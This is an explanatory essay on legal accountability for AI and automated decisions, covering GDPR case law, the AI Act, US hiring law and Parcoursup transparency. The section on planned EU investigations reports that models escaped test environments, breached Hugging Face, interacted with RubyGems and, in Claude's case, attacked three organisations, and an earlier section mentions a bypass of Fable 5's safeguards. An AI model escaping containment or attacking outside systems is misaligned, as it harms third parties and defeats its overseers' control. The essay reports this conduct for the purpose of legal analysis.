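### What has to stay secret

Companies have a real security reason to withhold some details. Someone who has a classifier's weights can study it privately until they find its weak points. When OpenAI released safety classifiers with their weights in 2025, David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, told Fortune (2025) that openness "can help attackers as well as defenders". Publishing exact thresholds and recent examples of requests the classifier missed carries a similar risk.

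The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the rate at which a filter blocks harmless requests. Publishing that a filter wrongly blocks 21% of Arabic requests and 1% of English ones would help Arabic speakers get the fault fixed, and would give an attacker little. The rate at which the filter misses harmful requests is more sensitive, because a detailed breakdown could show attackers which subject is least protected. A company could give that breakdown to an independent auditor and publish only a broad figure.

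Anthropic has shown that partial disclosure is possible. After the US government learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, the company trained a new classifier and reported that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It also admitted that the classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often, but did not say by how much. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in July the company explained how it decides which cybersecurity prompts to allow, monitor or block.

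Customers may have to pay for requests that were wrongly blocked. To disrupt organised attacks, Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology classifier and two others stop before any answer appears. It says false positives are rarest in these categories but doesn't give the rates on its help page, so customers can't check whether the charge is fair.

Users also need to know who set a rule so they know where to complain. On 12 June 2026, a US government order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. A user in Ohio lost access because of the order and Anthropic's decision about how to comply, so complaining about the model's caution would have been pointless.

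The security argument does not cover a filter that only enforces the university's own grant rules.

Users should be able to appeal a refusal without knowing which component made it. Anthropic has a feedback button for wrongly blocked requests and a verification programme for people who do defensive security work. Reports sent through the button help the company improve its classifiers, which benefits later users. The student who mentioned that she had stopped eating also needs a person at the university who can read her original message and decide on the 400 euros.

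## Decide who is legally answerable

A person who finds out which component decided her case still needs an organisation that has to explain or correct the result. A scoring company can say that the bank refused the loan, and the bank can say that it relied on the score. In 2023 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), largely stopped scoring companies from using the bank's refusal as an excuse.

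### SCHUFA's score and the bank's refusal

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret the law.

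Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Under the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, in this case a credit score. Nobody disputed that software produced the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", so the score played "a determining role". The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it.

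The court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind its score. The bank might have to, but it couldn't, because banks generally don't know how the agency calculates its scores. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that, under the court's reading, the Article 22 duties fall on the agency as well as the lender. Such scoring is unlawful unless a contract makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The safeguards include the chance to have a human intervene and to contest the result.

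The ruling depends heavily on the facts presented to the court. According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, it was less clear whether a score could be a decision at all, and the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what lenders do. The answer might be different for a bank that often lends to people with poor scores.

The hardship assistant could meet the same test. An officer who clears 300 recommendations in four hours has 48 seconds for each, and if officers almost never depart from the assistant's advice, the recommendation probably determines the outcome. But the platform company's legal role may differ from SCHUFA's. SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business and was legally a controller, the party that determines why and how to use personal data. A platform that handles the student's data only on the university's instructions is a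 processor, so the duty to explain would stay with the university. The university would then need a contract that obliges the platform to help.

### How much explanation the person can demand

*How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, an analysis by the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that the SCHUFA judgment left open how much a person can learn about an automated decision. The CJEU answered that question in an Austrian case, in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit information company, found her credit standing insufficient. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation of an automated decision must enable the person affected to understand and challenge it.

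In the full judgment, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the court required a description of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the person's data. A complicated formula is not enough, since most people could not use it. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) advises companies to explain the algorithm rather than disclose it.

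Suppose the university tells the student that she would have got the 400 euros if her monthly income had been 50 euros lower. She can check whether it used the right income and this year's ceiling, but she can't tell that the router sent her request to the small model. The explanation shows only how a different input would have changed the result of the whole chain, so it helps her contest the result more than it helps anyone find the faulty component. If the assistant gives different answers to the same request, the university would also have to run the altered case many times before it could say what would have happened.

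The word "actually" matters for AI products because a system card would not explain what an assistant with its own prompt, documents and filters did in one student's case.

A company that considers the information a trade secret must still give it to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person should see, Arthur Cox reports. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access that would reveal a trade secret, according to the press release reprinted in Lawyersweek's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An independent body therefore looks at the weights even if the applicant never does. The right to this information belongs only to the person whose data the company used, so a student union in UNEF's position could not rely on it.

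### When a committee follows its spreadsheet

A Parcoursup committee that usually follows its spreadsheet resembles a bank that usually follows the score. The CJEU considered what the score did in practice and gave little weight to who formally refused the loan. The court also worried about circumvention. If a final signature were enough to make a decision human, any organisation could avoid Article 22 by having someone sign a list. The spreadsheet's formula would not be exempt for being simple, because the GDPR defines profiling as any automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, which would include a weighted average of school marks.

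There are good arguments on the other side. The total in the ministry's spreadsheet includes the committee's compulsory qualitative mark, so it does not come solely from automated processing. The university also holds both the spreadsheet and the power to decide, so it can explain the result, whereas OQ's bank could not. And French law requires human assessment, a guarantee the Constitutional Council relied on in 2020.

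The French requirement is the weakest of these arguments. It describes what committees must do, and the banks were also formally free to ignore SCHUFA's score. The argument about the gap is better, but it shows only that the university is the right body to answer, not what it must answer for. The qualitative mark could settle the legal question, depending on how committees use it. If the mark counts for 5% of the total, raising it from 0 to 20 adds one point out of 20 to an applicant's score. If the committee gives nearly everyone a 12, the mark changes almost nobody's rank. A programme that uses its own spreadsheet may have no such mark.

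If the spreadsheet counted as the decision, a university would need a law authorising automated decisions of this kind. French law, as the Constitutional Council read it, forbids them, so the university would probably be in breach of both French law and the GDPR. The applicant could also demand the explanation described in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. However, the GDPR lets countries restrict access for some public interests, and France might argue that the secrecy of deliberations is one of them.

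The answer could differ between applicants to the same programme. Suppose 2,000 people apply and offers eventually reach rank 400. The spreadsheet ranks 1,600 of them below that line, and the committee moves 30 above it. The other 1,570, or 98%, stay below, which looks very much like "almost all cases". If the committee read only the 300 files nearest the line, the formula alone decided most of the rest. An applicant at rank 1,500 would have a strong argument that the spreadsheet rejected her, but an applicant at rank 410, whose file two teachers read and discussed, would not.

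Even 98% agreement doesn't prove that the committee deferred to the formula. Teachers who read every file carefully might agree with it that often, because many weak applications are obviously weak. To tell which happened, an investigator would need records of which files staff opened and for how long, the spread of marks in the qualitative column, and every change the committee made to the calculated order. The comments saved in the ministry's spreadsheet would supply some of this.

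A replacement test would be more convincing. A university could take 200 files from a past year and give them to two groups of teachers who had not seen them before. One group would get the real scores, and the other would get scores randomly raised or lowered by two points. If files with raised scores also rose in the final ranking, the teachers were following the spreadsheet. If the rankings barely differed, they were relying mostly on their own reading of the files. Nobody appears to have run this test on a French committee. The existing evidence supports a confident answer only for applicants whom a programme eliminates by calculated rank before anyone opens their files.

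### Models and systems in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, sets different duties for models and for products built from them. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks and go into many products. The Act's preamble treats it as a component, which becomes an AI system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider is the organisation that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the university or other organisation that uses the system.

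Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties mostly concern the model's developer and barely cover a prompt that a platform company writes later.

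For systems, the heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses. The provider must manage the risks of the whole product, design it so that people can oversee it, make it keep logs automatically and assess its conformity before selling it. The deployer must follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system and retain the logs it controls. A prompt, router, filter or scaffold inside a high-risk system is therefore the provider's responsibility, and even a good test of the model alone would not satisfy the law.

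According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), customers become providers if they put their own name on someone else's high-risk system, modify it substantially, or turn a system to a high-risk use. A university that bought a general chatbot to answer questions about the library, then wrote a prompt telling it to rank applicants, would take on the provider's duties without changing any code. The original supplier normally has to help with information and technical access, but it does not have to hand over its documentation if it has clearly ruled out high-risk use, which it can do in its terms of sale.

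The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in its original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. A provider could therefore describe the router in advance and let it switch between two assessed models every minute without substantially modifying the system. Whether a new prompt counts would depend on its effect. Correcting a spelling mistake clearly wouldn't count, but a prompt that treats every request without a bank statement as incomplete might, and someone would have to test it to find out.

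In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that a customer who retrains someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Few universities will come near that threshold, so their changes are much more likely to bring them duties for a system than for a model.

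### Does a hand-written formula count as AI?

The high-risk uses listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include CV-sorting software, credit scoring, and AI that may determine access to education, which covers admission. The Act's list also includes AI that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential public benefits. A hardship grant from a public university might qualify, though a lawyer could dispute whether it is "essential".

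The Act exempts some systems that only prepare a human assessment, and a programme might want to argue that its provisional ranking qualifies. But the exemption does not cover profiling, and software that scores people on their marks, activities and personal qualities would usually count as profiling. The Act and the SCHUFA judgment therefore lead to similar results here, since calling a score preparatory does not exempt it from the rules under either.

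All of this applies only if the software is an AI system. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and its preamble excludes systems that follow rules written solely by people to carry out operations automatically. A spreadsheet that calculates a total using coefficients the committee set itself follows such a rule and infers nothing, so it is almost certainly outside the Act.

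A formula with the same weights could be harder to classify if a program had learned them from ten years of past admissions. It would produce the same ranking, but people would not have chosen the weights. The Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude some simple statistical methods, so even a learned formula might not qualify. A language model that scored motivation letters would clearly qualify, even if its score made up only 2% of the total.

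The boundary makes some sense, since a learned system can pick up patterns that nobody intended. Rules written by hand are easier to check, but only for someone who can read them. In Parcoursup, the component that ranks the applicants may be both unpublished and outside the AI Act, although the Act lists admission as one of the most sensitive uses of AI. The GDPR doesn't have this gap because it covers automated processing of personal data whether or not the program counts as AI.

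### The rules in force in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of these duties in July 2026. The table follows the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026.

| Duties under the AI Act | Start |
| --- | --- |
| Original bans, such as the one on social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
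| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines a year later |
| Most other rules, including transparency about chatbots | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans, including one on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as admission, hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

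The student therefore has a right to know that she is dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt, confirms that the transparency duties kept their August 2026 date despite the other delays. But a company that sells admissions software does not yet have to meet the Act's requirements for logs, oversight or testing of the whole product. The duties on models came into force more than two years before those on high-risk systems will, so for now the law has the same imbalance as the system cards.

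The EU gave missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments were "more cosmetic than real" and mainly bought time. That may be too harsh, since companies would have struggled to prove compliance without the standards. But the delay leaves applicants without these protections for at least one more admissions round.

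### The planned EU investigations

The first major dispute over the duties on models concerns tests inside AI companies. In summer 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The EU's AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since 2 August, then asked both companies for information. They had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the office found these insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The office asked about security, including whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't escape, and about outside evaluation and monitoring after release.

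On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson would say only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

It is unclear whether the Act applies, and *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the same doubt. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, and lawyers argue that both incidents happened during testing. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, says that because the Act is product legislation, its powers over unreleased models are hard to interpret.

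The exemption has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but it is a doubtful basis for a fine when a model escapes and breaks into a real company, even though the break-in affects the real world. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an escape is not a planned trial.

The Commission's better argument rests on the duties for the most capable models, which it told Soares apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. On that view, a company with weak containment has failed to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of the model, whether or not the model was on sale. The Commission already appears to apply this reading to incident reports. Soares writes that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to submit a report the Act required about models that escaped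 a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. A court could still hold that the exemption takes priority, but the exemption would be much harder to claim if a company was testing a model it had already released, because it covers only activity before release.

These incidents were partly failures of the software around the model, which should have kept it off the internet. Under the Commission's reading, a model's developer would be answerable for that software during the developer's own tests, but not for a platform that later gave the same model careless permissions.

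People harmed by an escaped model might seek compensation under the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software and which countries must apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. Gori noted that manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. A court would then have to decide whether it is enough for a company to say it did not want the escape, or whether to examine what the company did to prevent it. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not help a student who lost a grant.

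### A hiring vendor as the employer's agent

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22, but a discrimination case in California raises a question similar to the one in SCHUFA. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. Every company rejected him. He sued Workday, not the employers, and alleged that its software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that its customers did the hiring.

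In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for Northern California, let the main claims proceed. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that it could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated to it their traditional job of screening out candidates. Mobley alleged that the software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than only applying the employers' criteria by rote. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, open to applicants aged 40 or over whom Workday's tools had screened since September 2020. She did not find in either order that the software had discriminated.

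Both courts looked beyond the organisation that formally refused the applicant. The consequences differ because OQ wanted an explanation, while Mobley wants compensation and a change in practice. Lin's distinction about rote criteria would also protect the supplier of an ordinary spreadsheet. If a committee types its own weights into the French ministry's spreadsheet, the committee has made the rule and the ministry has supplied a tool. A vendor whose program calculated the weights would be much closer to Workday's position. The Workday case doesn't settle whether a company that supplied only the underlying model could also be liable.

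Two recent state laws regulate models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places most of its duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, issue a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

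These laws cover some deployment decisions, because a developer must consider risks before releasing a model and, in California, when using it internally. But they address catastrophes, such as an event that kills more than 50 people or causes a billion dollars in damage. Neither law makes anyone answerable for a university's prompt or an employer's ranking, and people who are harmed cannot sue under either law.

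### Who answers for each component

The table assumes that a customer, such as a university or employer, buys a product from a vendor that uses another developer's model, and that a fault causes one person to lose a place, grant or job. The column on hiring law also assumes that discrimination occurred and that Mobley's theory, which remains unproved, is correct. "Empty" means the law in that column gives nobody a specific duty for that fault.

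| Component at fault | GDPR | AI Act, December 2026 | AI Act from December 2027, if high-risk | US hiring law | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filters | Customer | Developer, only for systemic risks of the largest models | Vendor | Customer, perhaps vendor | Developer, for catastrophic risks only |
| Router | Customer | Empty | Vendor | Customer, perhaps vendor | Empty |
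| System prompt | Customer | Empty | Vendor, or customer if its prompt created the high-risk use | Customer, perhaps vendor | Empty |
| Retrieved documents and memory | Customer | Empty | Customer for what it supplies, otherwise vendor | Customer, perhaps vendor | Empty |
| Model | Customer | Developer, for documentation and systemic risks | Vendor, with information from the developer | Customer, perhaps vendor | Developer, for catastrophic risks only |
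| Tools | Customer | Empty | Vendor | Customer, perhaps vendor | Empty |
| Scaffolding | Customer | Empty, except perhaps in the developer's own tests | Vendor | Customer, perhaps vendor | Empty |
| Person who acts on the result | Customer, with weaker duties to explain | Empty | Customer | Customer | Empty |
| Hand-written ranking formula | Customer | Empty | Empty | Customer | Empty |

The GDPR column is the simplest because the customer, here the university, is normally the controller of the whole process. The student can therefore complain to the university without finding the faulty component. The university must then trace the fault through its suppliers, using whatever rights its contracts give it. A vendor is also a controller if, like SCHUFA, it produces scores for its own purposes and customers draw strongly on them.

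Even where a cell is empty, she can challenge a public university's refusal under administrative law, and the university can sue a vendor that broke its contract. Most of the AI Act's empty cells should be filled in December 2027 for products that count as high-risk, but the cell for the hand-written formula will stay empty unless the EU changes its definition of AI.

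## Choose what to disclose, to whom, and check that it happens

A university can't answer for a refusal if nobody kept a record of how it came about. Once it has the records, it has to decide who sees which ones and when, because people want them for different purposes. A rejected applicant may want to know whether the programme used the right marks. A student union may want to compare the rules of fifty programmes, and an auditor may want to check whether one programme followed its own rules.

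### Forms of disclosure

| Form | Question it answers | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules published before decisions | Is it worth applying, and what will count? | Whether anyone followed the rules |
| Report published after decisions | Which criteria did the organisation use last time? | Why one person failed, or what will count next time |
| Reasons given to the affected person | Why did I get this result, and can I contest it? | How the organisation treated everyone else |
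| Confidential access for auditors | Do the published rules match the real ones? | Anything the public can verify for itself |
| Logs kept for investigators | Which component acted in this case? | Whether the rule was a good one |
| Notices of change | Does last month's test still apply? | Whether the change did any harm |

A pupil who learns in December that a programme counts maths three times can still apply somewhere else, but if she learns it in July, she can only use it to complain. A later report can be more accurate, though, since a committee may change its weights after seeing the applications. Publishing both an early and a later report lets anyone compare what a programme announced with what it did.

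Statistics on past admissions are a partial substitute for rules. Roussel and colleagues describe figures that Parcoursup now shows for each programme. One popular law degree, for example, "regularly" made offers to holders of the general baccalauréat with averages above 14 and "rarely" to those with 12. Applicants evidently find such information useful, because they ran the platform's admission simulator 14.5 million times in the last round. But a pupil with an average of 14 and a poor mark in French can't tell from last year's figures how much the French mark will lower her chances.

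Confidential access can answer questions that no published rule, such as a list of coefficients, could. The same committee reports that disadvantaged school leavers, and those who live far from large cities, enter prestigious programmes less often because they apply less or turn down more offers. It does not attribute the gap to the programmes' rankings. Readers without the committee's data, however, have to take its word for this.

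### A rule and a judgement about a person

Parliament treated a committee's criteria as part of its deliberations, and the 2020 ruling accepted this until the admissions round ends. The ombudsman and the Guadeloupe tribunal had already distinguished a formula from an assessment. In harder cases, it helps to ask whether the committee can state the instruction without mentioning a particular applicant. "Maths counts three times" is a formula by this test, even if the committee settled on it after reading 200 files. "Raise this applicant by two points, because her marks fell while her father was ill" is a judgement about a person, and publishing it would expose her and the teachers who argued over her.

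Some disclosures about a rule also reveal something about a person. A bonus for applicants who have fenced for France is formally a rule, but if only one applicant qualifies, publishing the number of bonuses lets her classmates work out that she got one. This is more likely in a programme with 15 places than in one with 900. The smaller programme can publish the rule and leave out the number.

Committees can also publish totals for their judgements without revealing any individual one. A programme could report that it moved up 30 of its 2,000 applicants after reading their files, and that 12 of those 30 had changed schools. Outsiders would then know roughly how much reading the files mattered.

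The ministry's guidance for programmes, *Note de cadrage rapport public d’examen de vœux* (2022), makes a similar distinction. It requires the public report to be general and to protect applicants' privacy, and strongly recommends that the committee prepare the report's summary table as soon as it has finished examining applications. If thousands of committees can describe their criteria this way each year, it is hard to argue that the criteria cannot be separated from the individual assessments.

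### Independence, gaming and trade secrets

In 2023 the deputy Philippe Latombe asked in *Problèmes de transparence de Parcoursup* whether the government would at last make institutions publish their local algorithms. The ministry replied that the law protects the work of the juries and that this had nothing to do with a wish for opacity. In another answer, published by the Assemblée nationale, it called the arrangement that came out of the 2020 rulings a balanced compromise.

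Protecting teachers' independence is a good reason to keep individual discussions secret, but a much weaker reason to keep coefficients secret. Teachers who have to defend every reason in public may rely on marks instead, because an average is easier to defend in court than an impression of a letter. Applicants with unusual careers would suffer most. But some committees already seem to make their first cut on numbers, so keeping coefficients secret has not stopped them from relying on marks.

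The risk of gaming depends on what an applicant can change. A pupil who works harder at maths because a programme values it is doing what the programme wants, and by December her marks from the previous year are final. Letters are much easier to tailor. If a law school announced that it gave two points for having visited a court, many more letters would mention court visits. The school could instead publish the letter's weight and the qualities it looks for, and release the detailed marking key after the round. A more serious worry is that lycées might inflate marks in the subjects that count most, but programme pages already name the priority subjects, so publishing exact coefficients would only slightly increase the temptation.

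Parcoursup should keep applicants' preferences secret from programmes to protect the applicants, as Roussel, Blaise and colleagues (2025) explain in *7e rapport annuel au Parlement*. Suppose a pupil prefers programme B but lists A first because she thinks B is out of reach. If both could see her list, A would have a reason to rank her higher, since she would probably accept, and B would have a reason to rank her lower. They add that neither applicants nor programmes can manipulate the matching algorithm. This is slightly too strong, because under this type of procedure a programme that knows applicants' preferences can occasionally gain by ranking them dishonestly. Hiding the preferences largely removes that opportunity.

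This secret has a precise purpose, and it is clear whom it protects and from whom. The case for hiding coefficients from applicants is vaguer on all three points.

Trade secrecy is a weak reason for a university to withhold its own criteria, because it doesn't sell rankings. A software vendor's code may contain a real secret, but the vendor can show the details to an auditor, as with the thresholds of safety filters. The criteria the university enters into the vendor's product still belong to the university.

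A more practical objection is that teachers in small programmes have little time to write reports. Parcoursup lists 14,810 programmes for the BTS, a two-year technical diploma, and many are small. For programmes that use the ministry's spreadsheet, though, the software could export the coefficients and cutoffs automatically, which would also be more reliable than asking a teacher to describe them from memory in July.

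### How many programmes published their reports

After the 2020 ruling, a decree of 26 February 2021 added to the education code a duty to publish an annual report. In its answer to Latombe, the ministry put the number of reports at more than 11,000 a year. It didn't give the number of programmes required to publish one, so the figure is of little use for measuring compliance.

Roussel and colleagues (2026) provide a better count for programmes in the 2025 round.

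| Situation | Share of programmes |
| --- | --- |
| Supplied the report on the previous round | 73% |
| Had not taken part in the previous round | 3% |
| Apprenticeship programmes that do not examine applications | 12% |
| Report missing without explanation | 12% |

Among programmes that should have had a report, about 86% had one (73 out of 85). That rate is respectable for a duty with no evident penalty, but poor for a legal requirement that was more than four years old. The unexplained gap of 12% is roughly 3,100 programmes if it refers to the whole catalogue.

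The committee therefore recommended making the reports compulsory for every programme that took part in the previous round, and penalising those that fail to provide one. Since the decree had already made the reports compulsory, the penalty is the important part of this proposal, but the committee did not specify one. Removing a programme from the platform would punish its applicants too. A prominent notice on the programme's page, saying it had not published its report, would take little effort and might be embarrassing enough to make it comply.

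A penalty for a missing report would also encourage programmes to upload a nearly empty one. The committee already finds the reports uneven in detail. It says that readers can extract the profiles of applicants rejected by selective programmes from many tables, but that the reports don't give the simple criteria behind the rejections, although the ministry's guidance expressly asks for them. Courbon and Gumbs, the two members of parliament who reported in February 2026, found that some selective programmes do list elimination criteria, sometimes at the very end of the report. These programmes are probably exceptions, and a pupil could easily miss the criteria.

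A selective programme can refuse applicants even when it has room for them. In their 2025 report, Roussel and colleagues estimated that nearly one in five of the popular selective programmes ranked too few applicants to fill their places. This practice alone left about 12,500 places empty in 2023, or 5% of these programmes' capacity. If a programme had to publish its cutoff, applicants and the ministry could ask why it was turning people away while it still had places.

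### Eight years of the same advice

In April 2026 the ethics committee complained that it had been repeating its recommendations on ranking and refusal criteria for eight years. In 2023 it wanted applicants to know some of the scoring scales (Corbier, 2023, *Plusieurs pistes avancées pour améliorer Parcoursup*). A year later its chair, Gilles Roussel, said that many improvements were possible but nobody was making them, according to News Tank.

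In June 2023, Senator Jacques Grosperrin, who had withdrawn his 2018 amendment on local algorithms, called the committees' ranking methods too opaque in a report covered by Le Figaro's *Parcoursup, un rapport du Sénat dénonce une procédure trop opaque* (2023).

In a survey for the ministry in September 2022, 22% of pupils said the general criteria did not help them understand what mattered for admission, according to Le Monde's *Quels sont les critères de sélection de Parcoursup* (2023). The ministry redesigned the programme pages for the 2023 round and added the percentages that applicants see today. The survey came before that change, so it can't show whether the percentages helped.

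The committee can only recommend, and it places responsibility for the criteria with each programme. The ministry runs the platform and writes the guidance but does not rank anyone. Everyone can therefore easily support transparency while the coefficients stay unpublished.

### Do the published weights match the real ones?

Courbon and Gumbs describe a lycée pupil who asked a selective programme why it had eliminated him before the final stage. The reply appeared to rest entirely on his marks, with a coefficient for each subject, although the programme had called motivation "essential" on its page and given it a weight of 15%. One case can't show how common such mismatches are, but the pupil could discover this one only because he had both the published criteria and his own explanation.

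A programme can also publish a true weight that means very little. Suppose the total score is 85% school marks and 15% a mark for motivation. The influence of a criterion depends on its weight w and on how widely its marks vary, measured by the standard deviation σ. If the two marks vary independently, motivation's share of the variation in total scores is:

share = w₂²σ₂² / (w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂²)

If school marks have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and the committee gives nearly everyone a similar mark for motivation, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the motivation mark accounts for about 0.1% of the variance in the total score. Even if both marks varied equally, it would account for only 3%. A report that gives the spread of each mark next to its weight would let readers see this.

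Official accounts also differ on how many files committees read. The ministry told Latombe that committees examine each file before ranking it. Roussel and colleagues wrote in their 2025 report that spreadsheets produce a first ranking, which committees then finalise by looking individually at "certain" files. The second account is more believable for a programme with thousands of applicants, and it also comes from people who defend the committees.

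Courbon and Gumbs were dissatisfied with a standard reply to applicants, which says that the programme's software calculates averages to help the committee, not to replace it. An applicant who receives this reply can't tell whether anyone read her whole file. Courbon and Gumbs made four proposals on the ranking tools.

| Proposal | What it would reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Build a shared library of local ranking tools | Which tools exist, though only to institutions |
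| State at which stage each criterion counts | Whether motivation matters before or after the first cut |
| Show elimination criteria on the programme's page | The cutoff, before anyone applies |
| Publish the algorithms used for the first ranking | The coefficients themselves |

The last proposal goes furthest, and the two members of parliament considered it compatible with secret deliberations. An auditor could check compliance by applying the published coefficients to the applicants' marks and comparing the result with the committee's list. Recorded adjustments should explain any differences. If they don't, either the published rule is wrong or someone changed the ranking without recording it.

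### The protests and the promise of October 2026

Pupils and students protested for five weeks in autumn 2026 over Parcoursup, class sizes, run-down buildings and the shortage of university places, according to Yaktu's *Parcoursup évoluera en 2027 avant d’être remplacé en 2028* (2026). Boursorama's *"Transparence" de Parcoursup* (2026) reported that on 20 October the higher education minister, Philippe Baptiste, offered deep and rapid changes to transparency but dismissed calls for Parcoursup's outright abolition as demagoguery.

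Six days later the government went further, promising in *Remplacement de la plateforme Parcoursup, plafonnement du nombre d’élèves par classe* (Ministère de l'Education nationale, 2026) to replace Parcoursup in 2028. For the 2027 round, it promised to make every programme's criteria public and understandable to everyone, and to explain each refusal. Boero (2026), in *Les lycéens ont gagné*, describes 2027 as a transitional year. Yaktu adds that the local algorithms would face stricter transparency rules.

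How much this changes depends on what the government means by "criteria". Programme pages already give broad percentages, so a programme could claim to comply by rewording them. Publishing every cutoff and the coefficient for each subject would be a real change.

The meaning of "refusal" matters just as much, because universities put unsuccessful applicants to ordinary degrees on a waiting list instead of refusing them. Courbon and Gumbs report that more than 19,000 people applied for 745 places in law at Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne, and 2,063 received an offer. The other 17,000 or so never got a formal refusal, so the promise will miss them if it covers only formal refusals.

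If it does cover them, software will have to write most of the explanations, because spending five minutes on each would take about 1,400 hours for that one degree. An automatic explanation can be accurate for an applicant whom the formula placed far down the list, but it would mislead someone whom the committee had moved by hand, unless the software also recorded the move.

Unions judged the measures insufficient and continued protesting, according to 24matins' *Parcoursup promis à la sortie, mais la colère lycéenne demeure* (2026). Youth organisations acknowledged some progress but wanted an end to selection at universities and 250,000 more places, compared with the 15,000 on offer. A disclosure rule could not fully meet their objection, because publishing a formula does not add places. It would at least show applicants whether they had lost out because of the formula or the lack of places.

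Universities had the opposite worry. The day before the announcement, France Universités' *améliorer Parcoursup et réformer l'orientation* warned that abolishing the platform hastily without a replacement would be a catastrophe. The association of university presidents accepted that transparency could still improve, and stressed that people, not "arbitrary algorithms", examine applications. That claim is hard to reconcile with the ethics committee's account of spreadsheets producing the first ranking.

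The government set up a reform committee of pupils and teachers, and asked for first recommendations by the end of November. Pupils', students' and teachers' organisations walked out of an early committee meeting over the presence of far-right and employers' representatives, according to Journal du Net's *Les organisations lycéennes, étudiantes et syndicales quittent la réunion sur Parcoursup* (2026). Venetitay (2026) also blames the walkout on unsatisfactory answers and the government's method, in *Comité de réforme Parcoursup*, an account for the teachers' union SNES-FSU. No recommendations from the committee appear to be public as of early December.

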